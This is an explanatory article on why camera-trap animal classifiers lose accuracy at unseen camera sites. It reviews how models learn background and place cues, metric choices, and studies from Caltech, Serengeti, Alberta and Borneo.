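# Background cues and transfer to new sites in camera-trap models: what they show about misgeneralization

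## How camera-trap classifiers learn and how place can mislead them

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when triggered by heat or movement. Ecologists leave them running for weeks or months and use the pictures to study which animals live in an area, how many there are and what they do. Over roughly the last decade, they have increasingly used machine-learning models to identify the animals. The models tend to do very well on pictures from the cameras used in training and worse, sometimes much worse, on pictures from other cameras. This is partly because a model can learn to recognize the place as well as the animal. If most of the training pictures from one hillside show coyotes, the model can learn to predict "coyote" partly from the hillside, which is useless or harmful on a different hillside.

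Camera traps suit studying this problem better than most sources of images. Beery, van Horn and Perona (2018) pointed out in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* that the camera stays in place and a sensor triggers it, so a photographer's taste doesn't affect what is in the frame. Researchers also know which camera took each picture, so they can leave all the pictures from one place out of training and then test the model on them.

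### What a camera trap records

Most camera traps take a short burst of frames each time something triggers them. In the pictures from the American Southwest that Beery and colleagues used, each burst had one to five frames, taken about a second apart. Wind and heat rising from the ground also trigger the cameras, and animals walk out of view before a burst ends, so a large share of the frames show no animal. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021), which describes pictures from the Wildlife Conservation Society, reports that up to 70 percent of the pictures at any given location are empty.

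Because the camera does not move, the trunks, rocks and hills behind the animal look nearly the same from one picture to the next, but the scene does change over time. When Beery and colleagues split their pictures at a single date, the later ones were harder for the models because the vegetation and the mix of animals had changed with the season.

Labelling camera-trap photographs by hand is slow. In *Animal Scanner*, Yousif, Yuan and colleagues (2019) describe studies that each cover dozens or hundreds of sites and often produce millions of photographs. In *Improving Computer Vision for Camera Traps*, Beery (2020) reports that the Idaho Department of Fish and Game had around five million unlabelled photographs from five years of work.

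### Training and scoring a classifier

A classifier is a model that assigns a label, such as a species, to an image. To train one, people label a large set of pictures. The model turns the pixel values of each picture into a probability for every species on its list, and a loss function measures how far those probabilities are from the correct label. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over many passes through the pictures.

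A classifier receives pictures and labels but no indication of which part of the picture each label describes. As Norouzzadeh, Morris and colleagues (2019) explained in *A deep active learning system for species identification and counting*, it therefore learns something about backgrounds too. A detector draws a box around each animal in the image. Its training data include boxes that people drew, so the animal's position is part of the correct answer. Drawing these boxes is expensive, and few camera-trap projects have them. Software can crop the picture to the detector's box and pass the crop to a classifier. The crop still includes some background around the animal, but far less than the full frame.

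The simplest score is accuracy, the share of images that the model labels correctly. For a single species, such as deer, precision is the share of the model's "deer" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of deer images that the model labels "deer". The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all species, counting each species equally however few images it has.

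The difference between accuracy and macro F1 matters because a few species usually dominate. Suppose a test set holds 950 coyotes and 50 deer, and a model answers "coyote" every time. Its accuracy is 95 percent, but its F1 is about 0.97 for coyotes and zero for deer, so its macro F1, the average of the two, is about 0.49. *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for models that face changed conditions, scores camera-trap models by macro F1 because rare and endangered species most need accurate monitoring. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) defines macro F1 as an average over only the species that appear in the test data. Two groups of cameras rarely record the same set of species, so a difference in macro F1 between them can come partly from which species are included.

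The generalization gap is the difference between a model's performance at familiar cameras, which supplied training images, and at unseen cameras, which did not. Some papers report it in absolute terms and others in relative terms, and the two can rank models differently. If one model's error rises from 10 percent to 20 percent, its absolute gap is 10 points and its relative increase in error is 100 percent. If another model's error rises from 2 percent to 5 percent, its absolute gap is only 3 points but its relative increase is 150 percent, even though it has the lower error at both familiar and unseen cameras. Beery and colleagues report the relative increase, so their figures look large next to gaps in percentage points.

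The choice of test set matters at least as much as the choice of metric. A random split shuffles all the images and sets some aside for testing, so nearly every camera supplies both training and test images. A held-out-camera test sets aside whole cameras. The random split is a good test of how well a model will label more pictures from the same cameras, which may be what a project with a backlog wants to know, but it is a poor test of anything else. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, treats testing at unseen sites as a requirement before anyone relies on a model in the field. He also resampled whole camera sites, where he could identify them, to calculate his margins of error, because pictures from one camera are not independent.

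### Two cameras, two species

A classifier that relies on place can still score well on a random split. In a small example, camera A has 450 pictures of coyotes and 50 of deer, and camera B has 50 of coyotes and 450 of deer. The rule "A means coyote, B means deer" ignores the animal but is right on 900 of the 1,000 pictures. Because shuffling roughly preserves the proportions, the rule scores about 90 percent on both the training and test pictures. Its macro F1 is also 0.90, so that metric doesn't reveal the problem either.

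At a new camera, C, with equal numbers of coyotes and deer, a model that follows the rule will label each picture according to whether its background looks more like A's or B's. Because the background at C carries no information about the species, the expected score is 50 percent.

A model that relies only on the animal could also score 90 percent. Suppose 80 percent of the pictures are clear and it names all of those animals correctly, while the other 20 percent are so dark or blurred that it can only guess. Half of its guesses are right, which adds 10 percentage points. Nobody could tell the two models apart by their random-split scores. Real classifiers are probably closer to a mixture of the two, naming the clear animals correctly and relying on the place for the rest.

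| What the model relies on | Random split | Deer at camera A | New camera, equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place only | 90% | 0% | 50% |
| Animal only, guessing when unclear | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Animal when clear, place when unclear | 98% | 80% | 90% |

The mixture has the best score on the random split, so training that rewards accuracy on these pictures will favour it. The place is informative at cameras A and B, so this is not a malfunction. The mixture also has a gap of 8 points, all due to the background, but it does no worse at camera C than the model that ignores the background. A background cue can therefore account for the entire gap without lowering accuracy at the new site.

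At a new site, the background cue can cause errors when it outweighs evidence from the animal. Suppose a deer is three times as likely as a coyote to produce a particular murky picture at camera A. Coyotes outnumber deer nine to one there, so the odds are nine to three in favor of a coyote, and "coyote" is the right guess. At a new camera that looks like A but has equal numbers of each, the odds are three to one in favor of a deer. A model that carries over camera A's nine-to-one ratio would still guess "coyote" and usually be wrong, while a model that used only the animal would usually be right.

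The column for deer at camera A shows that the place-only rule can sometimes be detected without a new camera. All its errors are on the unusual combinations, deer at A and coyotes at B, so breaking down the results by species and camera would reveal it, although in real data many of these combinations have only a few pictures or none. A test on a single unseen camera can also fail to detect the rule. If camera C looked like B and also had nine deer for every coyote, the rule would score 90 percent there too, so a convincing held-out-camera test needs many cameras.

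### Shortcuts, proxies and misgeneralization

"A means coyote" is a proxy: a rule that gives the intended answers in training, or most of them, but departs from the intended rule elsewhere. A shortcut is a proxy that a model learns because it is easy and scores well on the training data. Misgeneralization is the result, when a model applies outside the training conditions a rule that fitted them but is not the intended one. (Researchers speak of goal misgeneralization when an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal.)

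In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the idea with a toy experiment. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than chance, because it had learned position. At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels. No number of test pictures with the same arrangement could show which rule the network had learned. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same feature detectors across the whole image.

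Geirhos and colleagues cite a medical case that closely resembles the example of cameras A and B. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to predict pneumonia reasonably well. The hospital corresponds to the camera, and its pneumonia rate to the camera's species mix. Geirhos and colleagues also argue that larger datasets seldom remove the opportunity to learn such cues, because the systematic links between objects and their surroundings persist.

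### What else changes from site to site

Moving a model to a new camera changes more than the background. *WILDS* also lists illumination, colour, camera angle, vegetation and the relative frequencies of the animals. Beery and colleagues add weather, camera type and man-made clutter, and some of their cameras used infrared at night while others used a white flash. The animal's distance from the camera also varies, which changes its size in the frame and how much of its body shows. The species mix can cause errors even without background cues. A model that has learned that coyotes are common will tend to predict "coyote" too often where they are rare, even with every background pixel erased.

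These changes also tend to occur together. *SatoyamaCT* (Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues, 2026) contains images from three Japanese regions of mixed farmland and forest. All the still photographs came from one region, Mie, and all the video came from the other two, so, as Inoshita and colleagues acknowledge, a drop in accuracy between Mie and the others could reflect either the region or the type of recording. Accuracy remained 16 to 27 percentage points lower in Wakayama, one of the video regions, across four networks and several training methods meant to help with new conditions. The dataset consists of cropped images, which suggests that something besides scenery contributes to the gap, although the cropped images still include a little scenery.

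So a drop in accuracy at new cameras does not show that the background caused it. People who say that a model "learned the background" may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that the cue is available, meaning that the scene without the animal predicts the label. Counting the species at each camera is a first step toward showing this. The second is that the model uses the cue. Researchers can test this by altering or erasing the background, leaving the animal alone, and seeing whether the output changes. A heat map, which shows which parts of an image most influenced the output, is weaker evidence. The third is that using the cue causes the errors at new cameras. To show this, researchers must remove the cue's influence, keep everything else the same, and find that the errors fall. The mixture model in the table has the cue available and uses it, but the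 cue does not reduce its accuracy at camera C.

### Snapshot Serengeti in 2018

*Automatically identifying, counting, and describing wild animals in camera-trap images* (Norouzzadeh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) reported the best-known camera-trap result of that year, before anyone had carefully tested classifiers on cameras not used in training. It used Snapshot Serengeti, a collection of 3.2 million pictures from 225 cameras in Tanzania's Serengeti National Park, labelled by tens of thousands of volunteers. Three quarters of the bursts of pictures were empty. On a set of pictures that experts had labelled, the best single network named the species correctly 93.8 percent of the time, an average over nine networks reached 94.9 percent, and the volunteers reached 96.6 percent.

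The most widely repeated result was that the system could process 99.3 percent of the collection at the volunteers' accuracy if people took over whenever its confidence was low. The researchers estimated that this would save more than 17,000 hours of labelling. Most of the saving came from the empty pictures, which made up 75 percent of the collection. The system could sort all of these and name the species in 97.2 percent of the rest. Mongabay's *species recognition shifts into auto with neural networks* (2018) reported that the models had matched human volunteers on nearly all the images. In the University of Wyoming's release, *Researchers use artificial intelligence to identify, count, describe* (2018), one of the team expected that "the sky's the limit" as more people worked on the method and published their data.

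To avoid inflated scores, the team kept each burst of frames entirely in training or entirely in testing, because frames within a burst are near-duplicates that a network could memorize. They did not separate the cameras in this way. About 94 percent of the bursts with animals went into training, so a test picture would normally have come from a camera whose trees and skyline appeared in many of the training pictures. The same limit applies to their estimate that 3,000 labelled images would be enough for smaller projects to automate more than half the work. They knew of no other public labelled collection, so they simulated small projects by drawing random subsets of the Serengeti pictures.

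The 2018 figures were probably about right for labelling more pictures from those 225 cameras, but it was a mistake to read them as a model's accuracy at recognizing Serengeti animals anywhere. Most other results of the period could be misread in the same way. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) noted that most automated systems had used the same camera locations for training and testing. *Copy‐Paste Augmentation Improves Automatic Species Identification in Camera Trap Images*, by Mesnage, Corbett and colleagues (2025), described the Serengeti result as impressive but possibly misleading for the same reason. Norouzzadeh, who led the 2018 study, had changed emphasis much sooner, writing with colleagues by October 2019 that classifiers overfit to the backgrounds of particular cameras and that even projects with labelled data from similar ecosystems had struggled to use them. Between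 the 2018 study and that paper, Beery and colleagues had tested classifiers at cameras that supplied no training pictures and found that the error rate roughly doubled.

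## Caltech Camera Traps: the first controlled test at unseen cameras

Beery and colleagues wanted to measure how a change of location affects a model, so they kept other factors as constant as they could. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. Each picture has one of 15 class labels or the label "empty". Some classes are single species, such as coyotes, and others are broader groups, such as birds. All the cameras were in one region, so the test pictures from new cameras mostly showed kinds of animals that were also in the training pictures.

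The pictures belong to a larger collection called Caltech Camera Traps. (Caltech's page for the collection counts 57,864 pictures in this subset, which is also the total of the training, validation and test sets in the paper. The difference is too small to matter.)

### How they divided the cameras and the days

The researchers picked nine cameras at random as the unseen test set. They used pictures from a tenth unseen camera for validation, to decide when to stop training. The remaining ten were the familiar cameras. The researchers call familiar cameras "cis" locations and unseen ones "trans" locations, from the Latin for "on this side of" and "across".

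At the familiar cameras, pictures from odd-numbered days went into the test set, and those from even-numbered days went into the training and validation sets. The full split had 13,553 training images, 15,827 test images from familiar cameras and 23,275 test images from unseen cameras.

They alternated days because seasonal change had made the later pictures harder when they split the data at a single date. A single cut-off date would have added some errors caused by the new season to the error at familiar cameras, making the gap between familiar and unseen cameras look smaller than it was.

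The drawback of this choice is that the familiar-camera test is close to a best case. A test picture from Wednesday can show the same weeds at the same height as a training picture from Tuesday, and quite possibly the same coyote. The gap is therefore between performance at a new place and performance at a place that the training data covered the day before.

The way the researchers chose their models also helped the unseen-camera results. In each experiment, they saved the version that did best on validation pictures from familiar cameras and the version that did best on pictures from the unseen validation camera, and they used the second to test transfer. A project moving a model to a new site couldn't make that choice without labelled pictures from outside its training cameras.

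### Error rates for whole images and crops

The classifier was Inception V3, a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers trained it once on whole images and once on crops. People drew the boxes used for cropping, so detector errors did not affect the results.

They also scored the models in three ways. The simplest method scores each frame separately. The other two score the burst of frames from a single trigger, and count it as correct either if the model's most confident answer is right or if its answer for any frame is right. The last method is optimistic, since nobody in the field would know which frame's answer to trust.

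| Scoring | Whole images, familiar | Whole images, unseen | Rise in error | Crops, familiar | Crops, unseen | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each frame alone | 19.06% | 41.04% | 115% | 8.14% | 19.56% | 140% |
| Most confident frame in the burst | 17.70% | 34.53% | 95% | 7.06% | 15.77% | 123% |
| Any frame in the burst correct | 14.92% | 28.69% | 92% | 5.52% | 12.06% | 118% |

In the text, Beery and colleagues report a 92 percent rise for crops in the most favourable case, but their table shows 118 percent. The table is right, because 12.06 divided by 5.52 is 2.18. The 92 percent is the figure for whole images under the same scoring, so it was probably copied from the neighbouring column by mistake. The mistake makes it look as though cropping left the relative gap unchanged, when the gap was wider for crops.

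Ecologists have tended to quote the result as a single accuracy. *Can CNN-based species classification generalise across variation in habitat* (2022) lists it as 59 percent at unseen cameras, next to 68.7 percent and 82 percent from other studies. Those studies used different species and pictures, so comparing the three numbers reveals little about which model transferred best. It is more useful to compare the 59 percent with the 81 percent that the same network reached at familiar cameras.

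### Why one gap halves while the other grows

Cropping reduces the absolute generalization gap but increases the relative one. For whole images, error rises from 19.06 percent at familiar cameras to 41.04 percent at unseen cameras, a gap of 21.98 percentage points. For crops, it rises from 8.14 to 19.56 percent, a gap of 11.42 points, or 52 percent as large. Relative to error at familiar cameras, these are increases of 115 percent for whole images and 140 percent for crops.

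Cropping cut the error by 57 percent at familiar cameras and by 52 percent at unseen ones. Because both errors fell by about half, the difference between them also fell by about half. The ratio of unseen-camera error to familiar-camera error rose because the familiar-camera error fell by a slightly larger percentage.

The absolute gap matters most for planning the work. Per 1,000 pictures, moving to a new camera adds about 220 mistakes with whole images and about 114 with crops. The relative gap better shows how much a test at familiar cameras underestimates mistakes at new ones. Someone who had tested the crop model only at familiar cameras would have expected 81 mistakes per 1,000 and got 196. The crop model was the better of the two, but its test score was further off in proportion.

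Neither number is the only correct measure of the gap, which can also be expressed as a change in the odds of a mistake. Moving to an unseen camera multiplied those odds by about 3.0 for whole images and 2.7 for crops, so by this measure cropping changed the gap only slightly.

### Training examples, and the smaller loss in detection

Beery and colleagues also plotted each class's error against its number of training examples. They fitted lines to these points and estimated that a class would need 10,000 training examples to reach the same error at unseen cameras as it did with 500 at familiar cameras.

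This is a rough estimate. The classes scatter widely around the lines, which on average explain only about a quarter of the variation. The whole training set had 13,553 pictures across 15 classes, so 10,000 examples of one class is almost certainly an extrapolation. The lines also compare common species with rare ones, not the same species with different numbers of pictures. Nor does the estimate show that 20 times as many pictures from the same ten cameras would be enough, since extra pictures from one location add little information about others.

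Detection performance fell much less than classification performance at unseen cameras. The researchers merged all species into one class and trained two detectors to find animals. They measured average precision, which is high when a detector finds most of the animals and draws few false boxes. One detector fell from 77.1 at familiar cameras to 70.2 at unseen ones, and the other from 77.6 to 71.4. Error, measured as the shortfall from 100, rose by 30 and 28 percent, compared with 115 percent for classifying whole images.

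The detector's smaller loss is what we would expect if place cues caused the classifiers' trouble, because a detector with a single class can't benefit from one camera recording mostly coyotes and another mostly deer. But the loss could also be smaller because the detector learned one class from all the animals together, while the classifier had few examples of its rarer species. Telling a coyote from a bobcat in unfamiliar light is probably also harder than detecting an animal. The scores measure different things too, so the comparison of 30 with 115 is only suggestive.

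### How far the results implicate the background

The test shows that the classifiers transferred poorly to these nine cameras. The paper also presents several pieces of evidence on whether learned backgrounds were the reason.

Beery and colleagues checked whether the overall species mix, which could differ between the two groups of cameras, explained the higher error, and concluded that it did not. Without that check, one could suppose that the unseen cameras simply recorded more of the species that are hard to recognize. A later paper that reused the split, *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes* (2020), supports the conclusion. Across two networks, error on deer, which were rare in the training pictures, rose from 48–50 percent at familiar cameras to 82–89 percent at unseen ones. Error on the other species rose from 11–12 percent to 30–33 percent. Since both groups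 got worse, a change in the share of deer could not produce the whole rise. (Deer have the larger absolute gap and the other species the larger relative one, partly because an error rate that starts at 50 percent can't more than double.)

However, a background cue depends on the mix of species at each camera, which the overall mix can't show. Suppose one training camera has nine coyotes for every deer, another has the reverse, and the unseen cameras are a second such pair. Both groups have equal numbers of coyotes and deer overall, yet a model that has tied species to places will make mistakes whenever the coyote-rich unseen camera looks like the deer-rich training camera. According to Caltech's page, each location has its own distribution of classes, and these are difficult to overcome. So the cue was probably available to the models.

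The researchers' first classifier had to recognize empty pictures as well as the 15 animal classes. They suspected that having to find and name the animal at the same time made the model overfit to the training backgrounds, so they removed the empty pictures and trained again. Error fell from 20.83 to 19.06 percent at familiar cameras and from 41.08 to 41.04 percent at unseen cameras.

That is evidence against the empty pictures as the source of the problem, but not against background cues in general, because among pictures that contain an animal, knowing which camera took the picture is just as useful for predicting the species whether or not the training set includes empty pictures.

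They also tried adversarial domain adaptation, but it did not close the gap. Such methods usually train a second network to predict which place or dataset a picture came from, using the classifier's features, and then adjust those features until the second network fails. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, gave a reason to expect this approach to fail whether or not place information was the problem. Forcing the features to have the same distribution everywhere is a mistake when the thing being predicted is distributed differently from place to place. If camera A records mostly coyotes and camera B mostly deer, a feature that identifies coyotes perfectly will be common at A and rare at B. The second network can use that feature to identify the camera, so the method will tend to suppress it along with the background features.

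Cropping the images is the closest the paper comes to removing the background. It reduced the error rate by 21.5 percentage points at unseen cameras and 10.9 at familiar ones, which fits the idea that scenery had been causing extra errors at new places. But the proportional reduction was slightly smaller at unseen cameras, which is closer to what one would expect if cropping made animals easier to recognize everywhere.

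Cropping very likely made the images easier to classify. Inception V3 shrinks each picture to a small fixed size, so an animal that fills a twentieth of the frame has few pixels left, while in a crop it fills most of the input. A crop also shows the classifier where the animal is. Error at familiar cameras fell by more than half, when it should have risen if the main effect had been the loss of scenery, a useful cue there. Any loss from the missing scenery was smaller than the gain from the larger animal, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

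The 11.42 points that remain after cropping are just as ambiguous. They could come from scenery left inside the boxes, or from changes that cropping doesn't remove, such as those in lighting and species mix. The background very likely played some part in these results, given how much the species mix differed between cameras, but comparing familiar with unseen cameras can't separate its effect from the effects of the other changes.

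### More training cameras

If classifiers learn the peculiarities of individual places, training on more places should help. In supplementary experiments, Beery and colleagues trained on one, two, three, five and ten cameras, and accuracy at unseen cameras improved as they added cameras. This is consistent with the background account, because a cue that holds at one camera is less likely to hold at ten. But there are also other possible explanations, since each new camera adds more pictures, more individual animals, and sometimes a species that the earlier cameras had not recorded.

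The researchers also varied the number of images per camera and tried other cameras for validation. Trying other cameras was a sensible precaution, since the main results relied on a single unseen camera, with 1,725 images, to choose the version of the model expected to transfer best. The supplement reports 83.4 percent accuracy on crops, whereas the 19.56 percent error in the main table implies 80.4 percent. This three-point discrepancy is small next to the eleven-point gap, but it is a reason not to rely on the decimals.

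A larger uncertainty is that the more than 23,000 pictures in the unseen test set come from only nine cameras. One camera with an awkward angle and many animals could move the average by several points. The finding that models do worse at new cameras is reliable, and other groups have since found the same, but the doubling of error here doesn't imply that it will double at the next site.

### The cow on the beach

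The paper's best-known example, shown in its opening figure, uses photographs of cows rather than camera-trap images. Beery and colleagues ran three photographs through Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with high confidence. For two pictures of cows on a beach, the five most confident labels included "beach" and "water" but not "cow".

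The cow pictures are a good illustration but weak evidence. There are only three, the cows differ in more than their surroundings, and the service's training data are unknown. A service that labels everything in a scene may also omit the cow because the beach gives it many other things to label.

Other researchers later expanded on the figure. Arjovsky and colleagues added camels, asking readers to imagine a network that trains on cows in green pastures and camels in deserts and then fails on cows on sandy beaches. They called this a thought experiment, though they cited the camera-trap paper for the problem of classifying cows and camels. A year later, *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) reported that Beery and colleagues had trained a convolutional network to tell camels from cows and that it had picked up the link with the landscape, but they had trained no such network.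 *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) also cited them when describing what "is found" after training.

Geirhos and colleagues stayed closer to the original, but they too cited the beach cow for the general claim that deep networks misclassify cows in unexpected places. The claim may well be true, and they cite other studies of how much models depend on context. But a reader who follows the citation looking for an experiment on pastures and deserts will find three photographs, followed by a careful experiment on a different question.

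### The iWildCam 2018 challenge

The larger Caltech collection reached other researchers before the paper did. The iWildCam competition opened in March 2018 and closed on 4 June, and Beery and colleagues posted the paper in July. Beery, Mac Aodha and colleagues, in *The iWildCam 2018 Challenge Dataset*, describe 292,732 images from 143 cameras in the American Southwest. They drew 70 cameras at random for training, kept five new ones to help with validation, and tested on the remaining 68. (The version that Caltech released afterwards is smaller, with 243,187 images from 140 cameras. The 20 cameras in the paper are the part of the collection with boxes around the animals.)

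The challenge used 68 test cameras, far more than the paper's nine, but its task was easier because entrants only had to say whether a picture contained an animal. The organizers' own model, another Inception V3, was right 74.1 percent of the time. Ten teams took part, and the winner, Stefan Schneider, reached 93.4 percent. The organizers estimated that up to 5 percent of the labels were wrong, so there may have been little room to improve on the winning score.

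Schneider combined five networks, which he trained from scratch on pictures shrunk to between 50 and 150 pixels, with random flips and blurring. He also tried a domain-adaptation model to remove associations with location, but it did not improve his overall results. His entry therefore beat the organizers' baseline by 19 points without any component aimed at the problem the challenge posed. Shrinking and blurring the pictures may have removed some of the detail that distinguishes one place from another, but the competition didn't test this.

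The 93.4 percent score also does not show that the gap between familiar and unseen cameras had closed, because the challenge had no matching test at familiar cameras. And like the paper's detectors, the entrants did not have to tell one species from another, the task on which the classifiers had lost the most accuracy.

The next year's organizers did ask entrants to identify species. According to *Announcing the iWildCam 2020 Camera Trap Kaggle Competition!* (2020), they combined the Caltech pictures with new ones from Idaho, a different region with a partly different set of animals, and 336 teams competed. Later iWildCam datasets extended the test to many more countries, and DomainBed, a suite for comparing training methods, adopted pictures from some of the original Caltech cameras.

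## Canadian parks and Bornean forest: ecologists withhold whole cameras

Beery and colleagues presented their test at a computer-vision conference. Two years later, Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, published a version of it in an ecology journal, using a collection about as large as one park office might own. Parks Canada staff had collected 47,279 pictures at 36 locations in Alberta, ranging from dense forest to cliffs and open plains, and labelled them for their own work. The 55 labels cover animals, human activities such as skiing, and empty frames.

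### Five tests on 36 locations

The researchers trained six standard image networks, all pretrained on ImageNet, and tested each in two ways. The first test used a random split of the pictures. The second was a five-fold test, in which they divided the locations into five sets, trained on four (about 29 locations), and tested on the fifth (about seven). They repeated this with a new network each time until every set had served once as the test set, so each location was tested once with a network that had not trained on it.

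DenseNet201, the best of the six networks, classified 95.6 percent of pictures correctly in the random split and an average of 68.7 percent at unseen locations. The other five did slightly worse on both tests. Accuracy fell by 27 to 29 percentage points for all six, so the choice of network made little difference to the drop.

The 95.6 percent is generous even for familiar cameras. Each trigger produced five frames a second apart, and the researchers shuffled individual frames, so nearly every test frame had a companion from the same burst in the training set. Norouzzadeh and colleagues had kept bursts together in 2018 to avoid exactly this. Part of the 27-point gap therefore comes from losing near-duplicates and would have appeared without any change of place. (The text describes a 10 percent test set, but the counts in the species table come to 2,424 pictures, about 5 percent.)

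Some of the gap also comes from species that a network had never seen. Canada geese, for instance, appeared only at particular locations, and if all of those fell in the test set, the network had no chance of naming them. Averaging over five rounds doesn't remove these mistakes. They probably explain only a limited part of the gap, though. The 41 rarest labels make up about 8.5 percent of the collection, so a network that got every one of them wrong would lose at most 8.5 points. (A commoner animal that lived at only one or two of the locations could add to this.)

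F1 fell less than accuracy, from 0.794 to 0.698, but the two F1 scores may not be comparable. In the random split, F1 is far below accuracy, as one would expect from an average that gives rare and common species equal weight. At unseen locations, F1 is slightly above accuracy, which would be surprising for the same kind of average. Schneider and colleagues give the F1 formula for a single class but don't explain how they combined the scores across classes.

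The ecologists thought accuracy probably fell because of overfitting, with the networks recognizing some animals only against backgrounds from the training pictures. They did not test this by altering the backgrounds, so their result is about as ambiguous on this point as the Caltech one.

Their most practical advice was to collect at least 1,000 labelled pictures of each species, because the best network recognized about 97 percent of the pictures of species with that many. But this figure comes from the random split, so researchers with 1,000 pictures of a species from two cameras should not expect 97 percent at a third. *Automated single species identification in camera trap images*, by Burkard, Francazi and colleagues, which used cameras set up to photograph grey herons at Swiss streams, repeats the advice without mentioning the random split.

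### Why one withheld site is too few

In an earlier study, *Machine learning to classify animal species in camera trap images* (posted in 2018, published in 2019), Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues trained a network on 3.4 million pictures from five American states. It correctly classified 98 percent of other pictures from the United States and 82 percent of a Canadian set, a loss of 16 points. Schneider and colleagues suggested that this loss was smaller than their own because the American model was trained on many more pictures, and so on more backgrounds, and because the Canadian test covered a single location. The Canadian test was probably also easier because it covered only four species, all hoofed mammals. The error rate rose at least sevenfold in both studies, so the American model did no better in relative terms.

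The Alberta results give a rough idea of how much scores vary between single locations. The standard deviation across the five rounds was 5.7 points, even though each round averaged over about seven locations. If locations vary independently and supply similar numbers of pictures, averaging over seven of them divides the standard deviation by the square root of seven, so scores at single locations would have a standard deviation of about 15 points. A network that averages 69 percent would then often score as low as 54 or as high as 84 percent at one location. The Canadian 82 percent is inside that range, so it is weak evidence that the American model transferred any better.

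The same group's next model showed the problem directly. In *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2020) trained a model on pictures from 18 studies in ten American states and released it in the software package MLWIC2. More than half of the original 6.3 million pictures showed cattle, so they used at most 100,000 pictures of each species from any one location, which left about three million. The model recognizes 58 species or groups of species and scored 96.8 percent on a random split. They also tested it on four collections that had supplied no training pictures.

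| Collection | Pictures tested | Accuracy | Correct answer among the top five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatchewan | 5,200 | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Caltech Camera Traps | 218,147 | 56.2% | 74.4% |
| ENA24 (United States) | 5,285 | 50.7% | 64.9% |
| Missouri Camera Traps | 5,008 | 36.3% | 65.2% |

Testing the model only in Saskatchewan would have suggested that it was nearly ready for use across the continent. The abstract leads with the Saskatchewan result and gives the full range in parentheses. A second model, which only had to separate empty pictures from those with animals, scored 91 to 94 percent on collections from New Zealand, Tanzania and South Africa.

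Some sites are also difficult whether or not a model was trained on them. Burkard and colleagues trained a classifier on one heron camera and tested it on the others in the study, where its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on pictures with herons and on pictures without) was 27 points lower. They also ran MegaDetector, a widely used animal detector, without training it on any of their cameras, and its balanced accuracy fell by 8 points between the same two sets of pictures. So perhaps 8 of the 27 points came from harder pictures and the rest from unfamiliar ones. This correction is rough because MegaDetector detects any animal, not specifically herons, but few studies include even a rough control.

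### More places in training

Both Schneider's and Tabak's groups thought that a model would transfer better if its training pictures had more backgrounds. Tabak and colleagues tested this by training on one dataset, then three, then six, and so on up to all 18, and accuracy on the outside collections rose. But as with the cameras that Beery and colleagues added, each new dataset brought more than new backgrounds, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of backgrounds.

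Breadth also has to compete with nearness. The MLWIC2 model averaged 59 percent over its four outside collections, below the 69 percent that DenseNet201 reached after training on about 29 locations in the same parks. On the Caltech pictures it did about as well as the network that Beery and colleagues had trained on ten cameras in the region, although it had trained on roughly 200 times as many pictures. (The two tests used different labels and different parts of the Caltech collection, so this is a loose comparison.)

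In a better experiment, *Can CNN-based species classification generalise across variation in habitat*, Norman, Bischoff and colleagues used pictures from 681 camera deployments in Malaysian Borneo between 2011 and 2018. Logging had changed the landscape there to varying degrees, and ecologists had already graded the surroundings of most cameras on a five-step scale: undisturbed forest, disturbed forest, heavily disturbed forest, herbaceous scrub and open area. After removing empty, unlabelled and otherwise unsuitable pictures, the researchers had 378,000 left.

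The cameras took ten pictures at each trigger, and the researchers call each burst an event. They divided the pictures in two ways. The event-level split kept all the pictures from an event together, in either training or testing, so the test pictures came from new events at cameras also used in training. The camera-level split withheld a tenth of the cameras at each disturbance level and used only their pictures for testing. Each split had 14 classes of animal. For the camera-level split, a class had to appear on at least two cameras at every disturbance level, which avoids the problem Schneider and colleagues had with geese.

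They then trained a network on each combination of disturbance levels: five single levels, ten pairs, ten triples, five sets of four, and all five together. Within each split, all 31 combinations had the same total number of training pictures, drawn evenly from the levels included. A network trained on four levels was therefore trained on about a quarter as many pictures from each level as a network trained on a single level. The table gives the mean F1 on whole images.

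| Levels in training | New events, familiar cameras | Unseen cameras, same levels | Unseen cameras, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Two | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Three | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Four | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

With one level in training, F1 was about 0.45 lower on unseen cameras in the same kind of habitat than on familiar cameras, and only another 0.05 lower in a new kind of habitat. The 0.45 is approximate because the two splits used somewhat different pictures and classes, but most of the loss clearly came from the change of camera. A network trained in logged forest did nearly as badly on unseen cameras in logged forest as in scrub.

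Adding levels improved performance, and the gain can't have come from more pictures, because the total number stayed the same. Even at unseen cameras in habitats that the network had trained on, F1 rose from 0.32 with one level to 0.47 with all five, although the network trained on fewer pictures of each habitat as levels were added. This is a good reason for a project that can label only a fixed number of pictures to spread them over many cameras.

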